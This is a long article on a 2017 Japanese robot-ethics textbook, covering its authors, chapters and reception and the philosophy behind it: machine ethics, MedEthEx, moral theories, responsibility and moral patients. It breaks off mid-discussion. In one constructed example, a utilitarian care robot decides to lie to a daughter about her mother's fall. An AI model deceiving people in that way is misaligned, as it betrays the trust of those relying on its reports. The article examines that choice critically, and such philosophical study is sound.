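# Introduction to Ethics through Robots (ロボットからの倫理学入門, 2017) by Minao Kukita, Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Taku Sasaki

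## What the book is, where it came from and who has used it

*Introduction to Ethics through Robots* (ロボットからの倫理学入門) is a Japanese textbook of moral philosophy by Minao Kukita, Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Taku Sasaki. Nagoya University Press published it in February 2017. The book is short, at 187 pages according to the National Diet Library's record. The public libraries in that record, from Sapporo to Fukushima, all shelve it under 150, the Japanese decimal system's number for ethics. The classification fits, because the robots that appear throughout the book serve mostly as test cases for long-standing ethical questions about people.

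The method is appealing because a robot can have some of the traits that normally occur together in a human adult and lack others. An adult reasons, feels pain, forms intentions and answers for what she does, so we rarely need to say which of these makes her a moral being. A robot might follow every rule of decent behaviour without intending anything, or yelp like a dog when someone kicks it without feeling anything. Anyone who wants to say what such a robot lacks has to commit to a view about morality in general.

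Gengen Kusano (2017) calls this design "luxurious" because one volume covers both the current state of robot ethics and the main debates of ethics. His review, *書評 久木田水生、神崎宣次、佐々木拓 著 『ロボットからの倫理学入門』*, was written for a Hokkaido University journal of applied ethics. The following account of the book's contents is based on that review and on papers that cite the book by page, not on the full text.

The two central terms are *moral agent*, a being whose actions we can judge morally right or wrong, and *moral patient*, a being that others ought to take into account for its own sake. Kanzaki's Japanese term for a moral patient, 道徳的被行為者, means roughly "one on the receiving end of action". The two classes overlap, but not completely. Naomi Nemura, a philosopher who cites the book at length in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?"), gives examples from medicine: doctors owe consideration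 to a patient who has lost the capacity to make decisions, or to a child who does not yet have it, though neither is a moral agent in the strict sense. So one can ask whether a robot deserves consideration without first settling whether it can act morally.

*Robot ethics* is the study of the moral questions raised by making, using and living with robots. *Machine ethics* is the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements and act on them. Shinpei Okamoto, then a doctoral student at Hiroshima University, argued in *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* (2013) ("Two Ethics of Robot Development") that philosophers were dividing roughly along this line. Some studied what autonomous weapons or sex robots might do to society, and others studied how an artefact could become a moral agent. The textbook covers both. Its theoretical half also follows the order in which the wider debate developed. According to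 Inohara's survey of work on the moral status of robots, *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* (2022), people first asked how they could hold a robot responsible, and only later asked what they might owe it.

### Robot ethics in Japan before 2017

The 2011 collection *Robot Ethics*, edited by Patrick Lin and others, had no Japanese contributor. Lin told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had wanted one but couldn't find a suitable paper. Okamoto (2013), in *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot Ethics in Japan"), starts from that remark and shows that Japanese philosophers had been working on the subject for forty years.

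The earliest work in his survey is Natsuhiko Yoshida's *Philosophy of Robots*, from 1971, when industrial robots were spreading quickly through Japanese factories. Yoshida sketched three ways humanlike machines might change society. People might stop believing in anything transcendent once a machine had a mind like theirs. Humanity might divide into a few managers and a large majority whom they managed. Or, once nobody needed to do simple labour, everyone might compete fiercely to be first with creative ideas.

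The disagreement that matters most for the textbook came later, between Masao Kurosaki and Masayoshi Shibata. In 1998 Kurosaki argued that there is no ethics *of* robots, only an ethics of making and using them. We blame the owner when a fierce dog bites someone and the driver when a car runs someone over, and he thought robots were no different. He allowed that a robot might in principle have a mind like ours, but thought that for at least some decades nobody would be able to build one capable of bearing responsibility.

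In 2001 Shibata asked what building a moral robot would involve. He suggested giving it felt qualities of good and evil, which would arise out of its other feelings and judgements, together with an "illusion" that they reflect objective facts. He argued that a sensor for good and evil wouldn't work, because moral properties don't seem to be physical things that a sensor could detect. Deriving moral verdicts from the robot's interpretation of a situation wouldn't work either, because those verdicts would lack the motive to act that comes with a human moral judgement. By 2010 he was more pessimistic. Even a robot able to doubt and reject any rule would not share our birth, death, bodies or reproduction, and Shibata thought these shared conditions made a moral community possible. He did leave room for some weaker ethical relation between people and robots.

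Okamoto notes that philosophers spent more time on whether a robot could have a mind than on any of this. The agenda changed because robots were leaving the factory. Honda showed its walking humanoid P2 in 1996, Sony began selling the robot dog AIBO in 1999, and in 2004 an expert panel under the economy ministry reported on how people and robots would live together by 2025. That same year, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio held an international symposium on what he called roboethics. Kohji Ishihara started a Japanese research project on the subject in 2009. Humanoids had amazed visitors to the 2005 Aichi Expo, but Kojiro Honda (2013) observed in *工学倫理とロボット倫理* that the expected household robots had still not reached the shops. He thought open ethical discussion might help bring them to market.

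Some writers doubted that Japan was behind. Naho Kitano argued in 2005 that Europeans worry about losing control of robots, while Japanese readers grew up with friendly ones like Astro Boy and Doraemon, in a culture that readily accepts that objects can have souls. She thought a Japanese robot ethics would be about humans and robots living together.

Kukita's own contribution, a 2005 paper on robots in fiction, is the clearest forerunner of the book. It starts with a problem in the "whydunit", the detective story whose puzzle is the culprit's motive. Human motives can be so strange that reasoning from the clues can't justify the solution. Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* avoids the problem because its robots act from three fixed laws (don't harm humans, obey them, protect yourself, in that order of priority), so the reader can derive their odd behaviour much as one derives a theorem. Kukita argued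 that readers find the laws so convincing because each one abstracts from a principle people already follow. On his reading, the stories are really about human beings who get into trouble because they are bound by rules.

Kukita turned this into a programme called "synthetic ethics". Some researchers in animal behaviour simulate processes that nobody can observe directly, such as the evolution of language, to understand them. He proposed studying morality the same way, by trying to build it into machines and watching how it might arise and develop. He thought this was worth doing even though he had judged, in a 2009 paper, that robots were unlikely to become real moral agents or patients.

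### The authors

All three authors have ties to Kyoto University. Kukita took his degrees there, finishing his doctorate in 2005, and his early papers are about Russell, Frege and Cantor, according to Nagoya University's *KUKITA Minao* (2025). On an older Nagoya staff page, he says his central question is how words get their meanings. He has been an associate professor at Nagoya since 2014 and was in its Graduate School of Information Science when the book came out, according to his entry in the grants database of the National Institute of Informatics (NII).

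Kanzaki is an ethicist. NII's *Kanzaki Nobutsugu* lists him as an assistant professor at Kyoto until 2011, then at Shiga University, and from 2016 as a professor at Nanzan University in Nagoya. Before turning to robots, he worked on environmental ethics and had a grant to study how we can know the value of nature. That work is useful background for a chapter on who or what counts morally.

Sasaki is a Locke scholar who published a monograph on Locke's moral philosophy, developed from his Kyoto doctoral thesis, in the same year as the textbook. In *書評 佐々木拓著『ジョン・ロックの道徳哲学』*, Takumichi Kojo describes the monograph as a bold attempt to read Locke's *Essay concerning Human Understanding* as a systematic work of secular moral philosophy. Sasaki has also written on free will in *生き方が責任を作る*, where he asks whether being responsible for an act requires that one could have done otherwise, and finds both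 of the usual answers unsatisfactory.

NII credits the textbook to two research grants, apparently the ones that Kukita and Kanzaki led separately from 2016. One was on revising the concept of morality in the light of science, and the other was on a Japanese "Ethics for Society with robots". The book was out by February 2017, so much of the thinking must predate the grants, as Kukita's publications also suggest. He published a paper against killer robots in 2014 and two short magazine pieces, "Beyond the Logic of the Arms Race" and "Morality in the Machine", in September 2016. The second magazine piece has, in translation, the same title as the textbook's first chapter.

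### The eight chapters

Kusano describes chapters 1 to 4 as theory and chapters 5 to 8 as practice, meaning problems that existing robots cause. The theory includes the three standard accounts of right action. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Deontologists hold that we must do some things and must not do others, whatever the results. Virtue ethicists hold that the right act is what a person of good character would do.

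| Chapter | Question | Author, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What does acting morally take, beyond following rules? | Kukita (pp. 3–21) |
| 2 | Which norms should a robot follow: utilitarian, deontological or those of virtue ethics? | |
| 3 | Can a robot be a responsible agent? | |
| 4 | Can a robot be a moral patient? | Kanzaki (pp. 83–101) |
| 5 | Is there anything wrong in itself with social robots, the kind built to keep people company or entertain them? | Kukita |
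| 6 | What should happen to privacy in a society full of robots? | |
| 7 | Are autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision each time, worse than other weapons, and should there be limits on them? | Kukita |
| 8 | What will robot labour do to human jobs, and could robots have the rights and duties of workers? | |

Nagoya University credits Kukita with the introduction and chapters 1, 5 and 7. The page numbers and the full titles of two chapters come from Nemura's bibliography. Chapter 1 is "Morality in the Machine: Thinking about What It Is to Be Moral in the First Place". Kanzaki's chapter 4 is "No Robots Were Abused in the Making of This Film: Thinking about Moral Patients", a play on the notice about animals in film credits. No available source shows who wrote chapters 2, 3, 6 and 8.

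The page numbers also show roughly how long the chapters are. About sixty pages separate the end of chapter 1 from the start of chapter 4, so the chapters on moral theories and on responsibility must run to around thirty pages each, compared with nineteen each for chapters 1 and 4. The four practical chapters, together with any notes and index, fill at most 86 pages after page 101.

### Reviews, citations and courses

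Kusano's three-page review, in the November 2017 issue, is the only one that is easy to trace. Kusano, a science fiction writer and member of Hokkaido University, accepts most of what he reports but objects to chapter 5, arguing that future social robots will be far more manipulative than today's. He then pairs the book's arguments with novels and manga. He recommends one novel on privacy, in which a company pays all of people's living costs in return for all of their personal data, and another on weapons, in which armies everywhere adopt a cheap, sturdy entertainment robot as the "new Kalashnikov". He argues against utilitarian robots by citing *Andromeda Stories*, a manga in which machines built to make people happy shut a planet's whole population inside pleasant virtual realities. He regards such stories as thought experiments that philosophers could use, which is close to how Kukita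 had treated Asimov.

The most substantial academic use of the book is in Nemura's paper, published in a Nihon University bulletin in 2020 or later. She relies on chapter 1 to describe the methods and moral assumptions of machine ethics researchers, and on chapter 4 for the history of attempts to say who counts as a moral patient. She cites only those two chapters, both from the theoretical half. She disagrees with Kanzaki about whether robots already call for moral consideration. One review and one close reading are not much evidence for judging the book's influence, but a fuller search of Japanese journals might well find more citations.

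Kukita and Kanzaki went on working in the field. In November 2017 Kukita wrote *人工知能の倫理* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), a briefing for a Japanese government council on AI that covers other countries' policies, the literature and the ethical problems. He and Okamoto translated Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*, a much thicker book on how engineers might build morality into computers, which the same press published as *ロボットに倫理を教える* in January 2019. He was also one of six translators of Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* (*AIの倫理学*), which Nagoya's list dates to December 2020. In 2022 he returned to the subject of chapter 7 with a chapter on autonomous weapons and the transformation of war in a collection on the philosophy of military research. Kanzaki co-wrote a book on the ethics of space in 2018 and contributed an article on ethics to the journal of the Robotics Society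 of Japan in 2021.

There is even less evidence that anyone has taught from the book. No known syllabus, at Nagoya or anywhere else, sets or recommends it. Kukita's own courses have mostly been about other things. Nagoya University's *道徳科学特論* ("Science of Morality", 2021) was a graduate course on moral conflict between people of different cultures and on recent scientific findings about morality. *情報と倫理* ("Information and Ethics", 2023), also at Nagoya, was a one-credit elective for third-year students on how information technology changes people's understanding of themselves and their surroundings. Its 2026 syllabus set no textbook and listed one reference book, Kukita's new 『麦とTwitter』 ("Wheat and Twitter"). University libraries do hold *Introduction to Ethics through Robots* (Hitotsubashi's has a copy), but that doesn't show that any class has read it. Lecturers may also have taught from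 it without listing it, so the number of students who have used it in a course is unknown.

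## What a machine would need in order to act morally

Kukita approaches this question in chapter 1 through machine ethics. He writes that people who try to build moral machines have mostly tried to find the rules that human beings live by and then program a machine to follow them. His example, according to Nemura, is a system by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. They give the system experts' verdicts on particular cases rather than a finished set of rules, and it computes a rule that fits those verdicts. They hope the same rule will give good answers in new situations.

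### A rule from four verdicts

The Andersons wanted to fill a gap in W. D. Ross's moral theory. Ross held that we have seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve ourselves. Any of these can give way to a stronger one, but Ross relied on intuition to decide which is stronger. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing. They proposed to learn the priorities from cases on which ethicists already agree.

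Their program, MedEthEx, handles one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended, and she must decide whether to accept his decision or try again to change his mind. Three duties matter: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Someone scores each option on each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction).

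In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, although it would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his decision scores −2, −2 and +2. The experts judge that accepting it is right. Subtracting the rejected option's scores from the chosen option's gives −4, −4 and +3, so respect for a fully autonomous decision outweighs the worst possible result on the other two duties.

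The program learned from this case and three others. The last three columns show the same subtraction, always the value for the option the experts chose minus the value for the other option.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Verdict | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief for some symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour about the drug | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
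| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of true and false examples. The program has to learn when one action is morally preferable to another. The four verdicts are the true examples, and swapping the two actions in each case gives four false ones. The program starts with the rule that every action is preferable to every other, then adds and tightens conditions until they cover all the true examples and none of the false ones.

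Write *h*, *g* and *a* for the differences in avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Leaving out limits that no case could fail to meet, the program learned that the first action is preferable if any one of these lines holds:

- *a* ≥ 3
- *h* ≥ −1, *g* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1
- *h* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ −2
- *g* ≥ 3 and *a* ≥ −2

The antibiotic case satisfies the top line. A difference of 3 can arise only when the patient's decision is fully autonomous, because only then does "accept" score +2 against −1. Under the whole rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

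The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the answers ethicists agreed on in the 14 that weren't used to train the program. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, offered this as evidence that a machine can learn a moral principle from examples and use it to guide its behaviour, at least in a limited domain. They also put the rule into a second program, EthEl, which decides when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to tell a supervisor that the patient has refused.

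Fourteen cases are a small test, and the field was chosen partly because ethicists tend to agree there. A bigger limitation is that the program only compares three numbers, and people make most of the moral judgements before it runs. Someone has to recognise that a refusal comes from lifelong conviction and not from fear or a rumour, and record that as a +2.

### Moral rationalism

This project assumes what Kukita calls "rationalism", the view that morality rests on reason, so that anyone who grasps the correct general standards, understands the situation and can think well enough will judge correctly. The Andersons' design has a part for each of these requirements, but none that corresponds to caring about the patient. The learned rule supplies the standard, the scores describe the situation, and an automatic theorem prover carries out the reasoning.

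In the 2016 essay that shares the chapter's main title, Kukita uses the history of AI to argue against this assumption. Philosophers had long treated inference and calculation as the core of intelligence, but AI research in the late twentieth century showed that human intelligence has many other ingredients. He suspects the same will prove true of morality, and cites two lines of research. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a patient who could barely make everyday decisions after surgery for a brain tumour. The patient's memory and reasoning were intact, but he could no longer feel emotions. The economist Paul Zak linked trust and generosity to the hormone oxytocin, and hostility to testosterone.

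Neither example fully supports Kukita's conclusion. Damasio's patient had trouble with ordinary decisions. Kukita himself extends the lesson to moral ones, though he says only that emotion is then probably important there too. Zak's example involves a hormone, which can change how people behave without playing any part in how they work out what is right.

Anderson and Anderson had replied to the argument from Damasio nine years earlier. Evolution may have taken a roundabout route to human decision-making, they wrote, but a machine designed to learn from its errors needn't take the same route. They also argued that emotions carry people away and stop them doing what they know is right. This is a good reply if the aim is correct decisions, but less good if the aim is to understand human morality, as Kukita's was. He did not object to rule-based systems built for narrow practical purposes.

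His research project was called "Moral mod Science", after the operation that gives the remainder in a division. He wanted to build systems based on the new science of morality and see what part of morality science left unexplained. Kukita's 2019 report on the project is less one-sided than the essay. He notes that many scientists now stress emotion and the weakness of reason, while others, such as the psychologist Paul Bloom, stress reason and the damage that emotion does. He concludes only that both emotion and reason play some part and that nobody has studied well enough how they interact.

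### Right answers without moral judgement

If a machine answers moral questions correctly, is it making moral judgments? In chapter 1, Kukita connects this to the older question of whether a machine that behaves as if it thinks really does think.

Alan Turing proposed to judge whether a machine can think by its behaviour, since nobody can observe thinking directly. A tester sits at two screens. A hidden person answers on one, and on the other a computer imitates a person, perhaps by answering a sum slowly or incorrectly. The tester may ask for a poem or an opinion about music. If she can't tell which is the computer, Turing would say that it can think.

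John Searle replied with the Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that good answers don't prove understanding. A man who knows only English sits in a room with a perfect manual for replacing one string of Chinese characters with another. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes out good answers without understanding any Chinese.

Nemura gives the moral version. Imagine someone who answers every moral question by looking it up in a table. To an observer he seems to be making moral judgements, yet he may have no capacity for moral judgement at all. (She cites no page for this example, so it may be hers rather than Kukita's.)

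The doubt about MedEthEx concerns why it gives the answers it does. It handled 14 cases that nobody had shown it, so it isn't a lookup table, but that doesn't remove the doubt, because Searle's manual can also be used to answer new questions. Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so Kant thought his conduct had no moral worth.

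Curiously, the Andersons appeal to Kant to support their own view. They want machines that can cite the principle behind each decision, and they liken this to acting from duty. Citing a principle helps people check a machine's decisions, but it doesn't show that the principle matters to the machine, since the man with the table can cite his table too.

In a conference paper, *Can or Should AI Be Moral?* (2015), Kukita firmly disagreed with Wallach and Allen, whose book he later translated. They distinguish "full" morality, which involves consciousness and will, from "functional" morality, which is a matter of behaviour. They think machines can have only the functional kind and that we should settle for it. Kukita wrote that a Turing test can't measure morality. We can point to the things the word "apple" stands for, but "happiness" and "dignity" are hard even for us to grasp. He thought a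 machine could mean something by such words only if it lived among people and shared their fate.

According to chapter 1, a robot must be an agent, and not just a follower of rules, to act morally. Kusano describes this as a premise that the chapter confirms, which seems right, because the Chinese room alone doesn't prove it. A well-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Anyone who accepts that reply can say the same of a moral machine. Even if Searle is right, his argument shows that correct behaviour is poor evidence of moral judgement, not that no machine could judge morally.

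The Andersons' program MedEthEx, which extracted four clauses from expert verdicts, is now part of the field's history. Developers of today's language models instead train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, then adjust it by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, or that other models rate highly when applying written principles. This removes one weakness of MedEthEx, because a language model can process the patient's story in ordinary words without anyone scoring it first.

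The lookup-table doubt still applies, though. Rewarding good answers makes them more likely, but it doesn't show why the model gives them. When a user asks for its reasons, the model produces more text, which is open to the same doubt. Kukita recognized in 2015 that part of his criticism would also apply to neural networks and systems that search big data. His concern there was with authority. He thought human moral practice would change drastically if people got used to letting such new systems decide moral questions.

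### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, argues that a moral agent doesn't need a mind. He separates being a moral agent from being responsible, and so rejects the common argument that machines can't be moral agents because they can't be responsible for what they do. His example is a search-and-rescue dog, which tracks missing people and sometimes saves their lives, and which its handler praises and rewards. To the dog this is a game, so nobody can hold it morally responsible. But the dog plays a leading part in something that matters morally, and Floridi thinks this is enough to make it a moral agent. In his terms, it is "accountable" for the good or evil it causes without being "responsible" for it. We can still encourage such an agent to behave better. Floridi calls this approach "mindless morality".

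Many existing machines are moral agents on this definition, so calling something a moral agent means much less. It is good that the dog found the child, but it sounds odd to say that the dog did the right thing in the sense that a nurse does. Floridi shows that we can assess and correct a machine's behaviour without settling whether it has a mind, but not that the machine makes moral judgements, which the lookup table was meant to put in doubt.

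Others set stricter conditions than Floridi. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, agrees that a robot needn't be a person to be a moral agent. But he requires that it act with real independence from its programmers and operators, and that we can't explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. MedEthEx would fail the second condition, since we can explain everything it does with four lines of inequalities. Shibata, who in 2010 doubted that robots could join our moral community, listed three conditions in a 2022 talk: a body, a first-person point of view and autonomy.

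Kukita's position changed, though not towards Floridi's. In 2009 he doubted that robots would become moral agents because, in Okamoto's summary, AI had no intentions or purposes of its own and so lacked the spontaneity that moral motives require. In 2016 he still hoped to design an artificial moral agent based on sounder science. By the 2019 report, he had decided that the idea of "making machines moral" was misleading. Because people's surroundings, past and, increasingly, technology influence how they act, he no longer thought morality should be located in a single self-governing individual, human or machine. He thought designers should try to get good results from the whole system of people and machines.

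He never came to accept robots as moral agents, but his reasons changed a good deal. In 2009 he thought robots fell short of a standard that human beings met, but ten years later he doubted that human beings met it either. That doubt is hard to reconcile with a chapter that makes agency the test of moral action, and the book appeared in the middle of the project that changed his mind. His later view is close to one that Deborah Johnson had defended since 2006. Okamoto reports her proposal that we should always assess a robot's conduct as part of a chain that includes its developer and its user.

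### One robot and three moral theories

Even someone who doubts that robots can be moral agents has to decide how robots should behave. Chapter 2 uses the three standard moral theories to address this question. *What Is Ethics?* (2021), a chapter by other authors for readers interested in robots and AI, introduces the same theories and then discusses how to implement them in a machine.

The following example isn't from the book. An elderly woman falls in her kitchen at night. She isn't hurt, and she asks her care robot not to tell her daughter, who might want to move her into a home. In the morning the daughter rings and asks the robot whether anything happened.

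A utilitarian robot compares the effects on everyone's well-being. Anderson and colleagues wrote a simple program for this too, called Jeremy after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It scores each person's pleasure or displeasure from −2 to +2, multiplies by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 according to how likely it is, and adds up the results. With some plausible numbers, the robot's choice looks like this:

| Option | Mother | Daughter | Total |
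| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | +1 × 0.8 = +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Lie | +1 × 0.8 = +0.8 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Lie, if a second, worse fall is fairly likely | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | −1.2 |

The robot lies, but it would tell the truth if the designer thought a worse fall was fairly likely. The arithmetic is simple, but the designer has to predict how everyone will feel, and changing one estimate can reverse the decision. Many people will also object that the robot doesn't count lying as wrong in itself. For the same reason, it could kill one person to save five, and results like this led the Andersons to give up pure utilitarianism. They did think a machine would follow the theory better than people do, since it wouldn't favour its friends or skip the calculations.

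A deontological robot needs rules instead of forecasts. Kant's test is whether you could want everyone to act on your principle. If every care robot lied whenever its owner wished, no relative would believe a care robot, and the lies would stop working. So the robot mustn't lie. But if it has already promised the mother to keep quiet, it also has a duty to keep its word. It might then say, "You'd better ask your mother." That breaks neither rule, but the daughter will realize from it that something happened.

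The designer could add a rule for this situation, then another for the next one. Okamoto, following Wallach and Allen, doubts that this can work, because even Asimov's three laws produce conflicts and nobody can keep adding rules forever. Allowing exceptions is more promising. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) argues for non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. The rule "Keep the owner's secrets" would then hold by default, but lapse if she had hit her head. This solves the technical problem of stating exceptions, but someone still has to decide what they are, which is the problem Ross left to intuition.

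Virtue ethicists would ask what a kind and honest person would do in the robot's place. Such a person would probably have talked to the mother during the night, said they wouldn't lie for her, and encouraged her to ring her daughter first. This seems the best of the three answers, but it's the hardest to program. The Andersons set virtue ethics aside because it doesn't clearly specify the correct action, but Wallach and Allen thought it the best model. As Okamoto describes their proposal, the designer would give the robot a few basic virtues from the start, and the robot would learn what they require through experience, habit and teaching. Rules alone can give absurd results in particular cases, and a robot that learned only from cases could pick up contradictory standards.

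Virtue ethicists care about character as well as conduct, but a robot that has learned to produce kind sentences may be no kinder than the man with the table. A designer who chooses this theory therefore faces the problem from chapter 1. Okamoto also reports a different objection from Ryan Tonkens, who argues that engineers ought to accept for themselves whatever ethics they build into a machine. Those who want a virtuous robot should therefore ask whether a virtuous person would build one, and Tonkens thinks not.

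## Whether robots can be responsible and whether they deserve consideration

Suppose the care robot lies to the daughter, and the mother falls again and breaks her hip. The daughter could blame the manufacturer, or her mother for asking the robot to keep quiet. Chapter 3 is about whether a robot can be a responsible agent. If it can, the daughter could also blame the robot.

According to Kusano, the chapter presents illusionism (幻想主義) as promising. Illusionists accept that nobody can have ultimate control over what they do, but argue that moral practice needs responsibility and should keep it as an illusion. Kusano doesn't say whose view this is. The likely source is Saul Smilansky of the University of Haifa, who uses the same terms. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025), he names illusionism as one of the two main parts of his position on free will. He also uses "ultimate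 control" for what sceptics about responsibility demand. However, no available evidence shows that the chapter cites him.

### Ultimate control and a useful illusion

We normally excuse people for what they couldn't control. *The "Responsibility" and "Accountability" of Moral Agent in the Information Environment* (Nakamura, 2020) gives an example in which C shoves B, who then treads on A's foot, so A should blame C.

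The same question applies to C. He might have shoved B because of a bad temper that he owes to his genes and his childhood. Perhaps he could have worked on his temper years ago, but whether he had the will to do that also depended on what he was already like. To have ultimate control, he would have had to create himself. The philosopher Galen Strawson turned this thought into his Basic Argument, which Smilansky quotes. Strawson argues that nothing can be the cause of itself, but that to be truly responsible for our actions, we would have to be the causes of ourselves, at least in certain crucial mental respects. He concludes that nothing can be truly responsible. Chance wouldn't give C ultimate control either, because he has no more control over a random event in his brain than over his genes.

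Compatibilists reply that responsibility requires much less than this. Smilansky imagines a man who chooses schnitzel over spaghetti. Compatibilists and their opponents, whom he calls denialists, agree that the man could have had spaghetti if he had preferred it, and that he would have picked schnitzel again if he and the world had been exactly the same. Compatibilists think that acting on his own preference is all the freedom he needs, while denialists think he would have to be able to choose differently with nothing else changed.

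Smilansky thinks both sides are partly right. A woman who can't stop washing her hands gains real freedom if therapy cures her. It would be monstrous to punish a baby for waking his parents because he wants milk, but reasonable to punish a 17-year-old for doing the same. These differences in control matter morally, even though none of these people created themselves. Still, Smilansky agrees with the denialists that something important is missing.

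His proposal for dealing with that is illusionism. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he argued that most people have false beliefs about how free they are, and that these beliefs have mostly good effects. People who took the Basic Argument to heart might excuse their own wrongdoing in advance. They might also worry less about punishing the innocent, since the argument implies that the guilty don't deserve punishment either. So he would leave the common beliefs mostly alone, whereas some denialists want to abolish practices that depend on them.

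On this account, only part of responsibility is an illusion, whereas in Kusano's one-sentence summary all of it is. The difference matters for robots because, on the first view, if a robot had the ordinary kind of control that separates a teenager from a baby, nobody would need to pretend that it was responsible in that sense.

Sasaki's paper on free will, *生き方が責任を作る*, compares Robert Kane, who thinks that people have a kind of ultimate responsibility, with Daniel Dennett, who thinks they don't need it. Kane's example is a businesswoman who sees an assault while hurrying to an important meeting. Kane believes that the conflict between her conscience and her ambition makes her brain sensitive to tiny chance events, so that the past doesn't determine what she will do. Whichever she chooses, she acts on a motive of her own. Kane thinks that a few "self-forming" choices like this make us responsible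 for our characters, and so for the many actions that follow from them.

Dennett objects that a computer can produce numbers that look random by following fixed rules. Nobody could tell whether the woman's brain was using real chance or such an imitation, so it would be strange if her responsibility depended on the difference. He thinks children become responsible gradually, as adults ask them for reasons and teach them to give some. Sasaki concludes that we should start by assuming that people are free and responsible, and ask what takes this away. That is not illusionism, so the paper is a poor guide to the position of chapter 3, even if Sasaki wrote that chapter.

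Sasaki also raises a difficulty for both Kane and Dennett. B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community that brings up children to want only what it can provide. These children could meet both men's conditions for responsibility even though other people designed their wishes.

### A test of the argument on robots

Kusano doesn't report how the chapter applies illusionism to machines, so the following test is not the book's own.

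Lack of ultimate control can't be what separates robots from people, because people lack it too. People often say that a robot can't be responsible because its designers gave it its goals. This objection is decisive if responsibility requires ultimate control, but it then rules out the designers as well, since they didn't create themselves. Skinner's children, for example, had their characters planned by somebody else. We might hesitate to call them free, but few of us would excuse one of them for theft for that reason alone.

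That answers only one objection. In *Voiko robotti olla moraalisesti vastuullinen toimija?*, Visala calls people "pessimists" if they think robots will always lack some capacity that responsibility requires. That capacity might be free will, but it might also be consciousness. According to Inohara's summary, Kenneth Himma argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment is meant to be unpleasant, so the thing must have conscious states. People's lack of ultimate control does not answer Himma's argument.

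In a 2013 paper that Inohara describes, Sasaki instead used John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that an agent is responsible if the mechanism behind its action responds suitably to reasons. A care robot that keeps secrets but calls an ambulance for a broken hip responds to at least some reasons. On this theory, responsible action doesn't require conscious deliberation or any other mental process. Robots even have an advantage, since their mechanisms should be easier to examine than ours, though this was a safer assumption before large neural networks. If the theory is right, a robot could have ordinary responsibility without any illusion. This seems a better argument for responsible robots than illusionism, but it doesn't answer Himma's point about punishment.

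An illusionist would still have to show that moral practice requires holding robots responsible. The most likely case is a fatal accident involving a fully driverless car. In *人工知能の罪* ("The Crimes of Artificial Intelligence"), Satō contrasts a proposal to delete the program that caused the death, to satisfy the public's desire for retribution, with the objection that punishment is no burden to an AI. Deleting a dangerous program may well prevent another accident, but a measure meant only for prevention isn't punishment. Nakamura draws a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher James Moor. Unless a robot has something like consciousness, people can only repair or reprogram it when it misbehaves, so they remain responsible for it indefinitely.

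Apology is a more promising case. Kureha (2022), in *ロボットは謝るべきか?* ("Should Robots Apologise?"), observes that people hold society together by apologising and forgiving, and asks whether robots could take part. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech in 2016, the company apologised. In one manga, a character is furious at receiving an apology from a program and demands a human being. But Kureha cites experiments in which a robot's apology helped to restore trust. Robots that apologise may therefore be useful, for instance in handling complaints, though the benefit comes from the words and doesn't require anyone to believe that the robot is guilty.

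People also already believe in human responsibility, and Smilansky calls his illusionism "conservative", but someone would have to create the belief that robots are responsible. Manufacturers would have an obvious interest in having customers blame the product, and illusionism about people gives no reason to allow that. The case for the illusion about robots would be stronger if a robot learned from blame as children do, and if no ordinary retraining would work as well.

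### Who counts, from people to ecosystems

In chapter 4, Kanzaki turns from responsibility to moral patients. According to Nemura, Kanzaki finds that philosophers have widened this group several times. Modern Western ethics started with autonomous human beings. Kant based respect for persons on their free will, which made moral agents and moral patients the same group.

Peter Singer bases moral consideration on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain rather than on free will. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and he argues that we should give equal weight to equal interests, regardless of species. He calls ignoring an animal's pain because the animal isn't human "speciesism" and compares it to racism.

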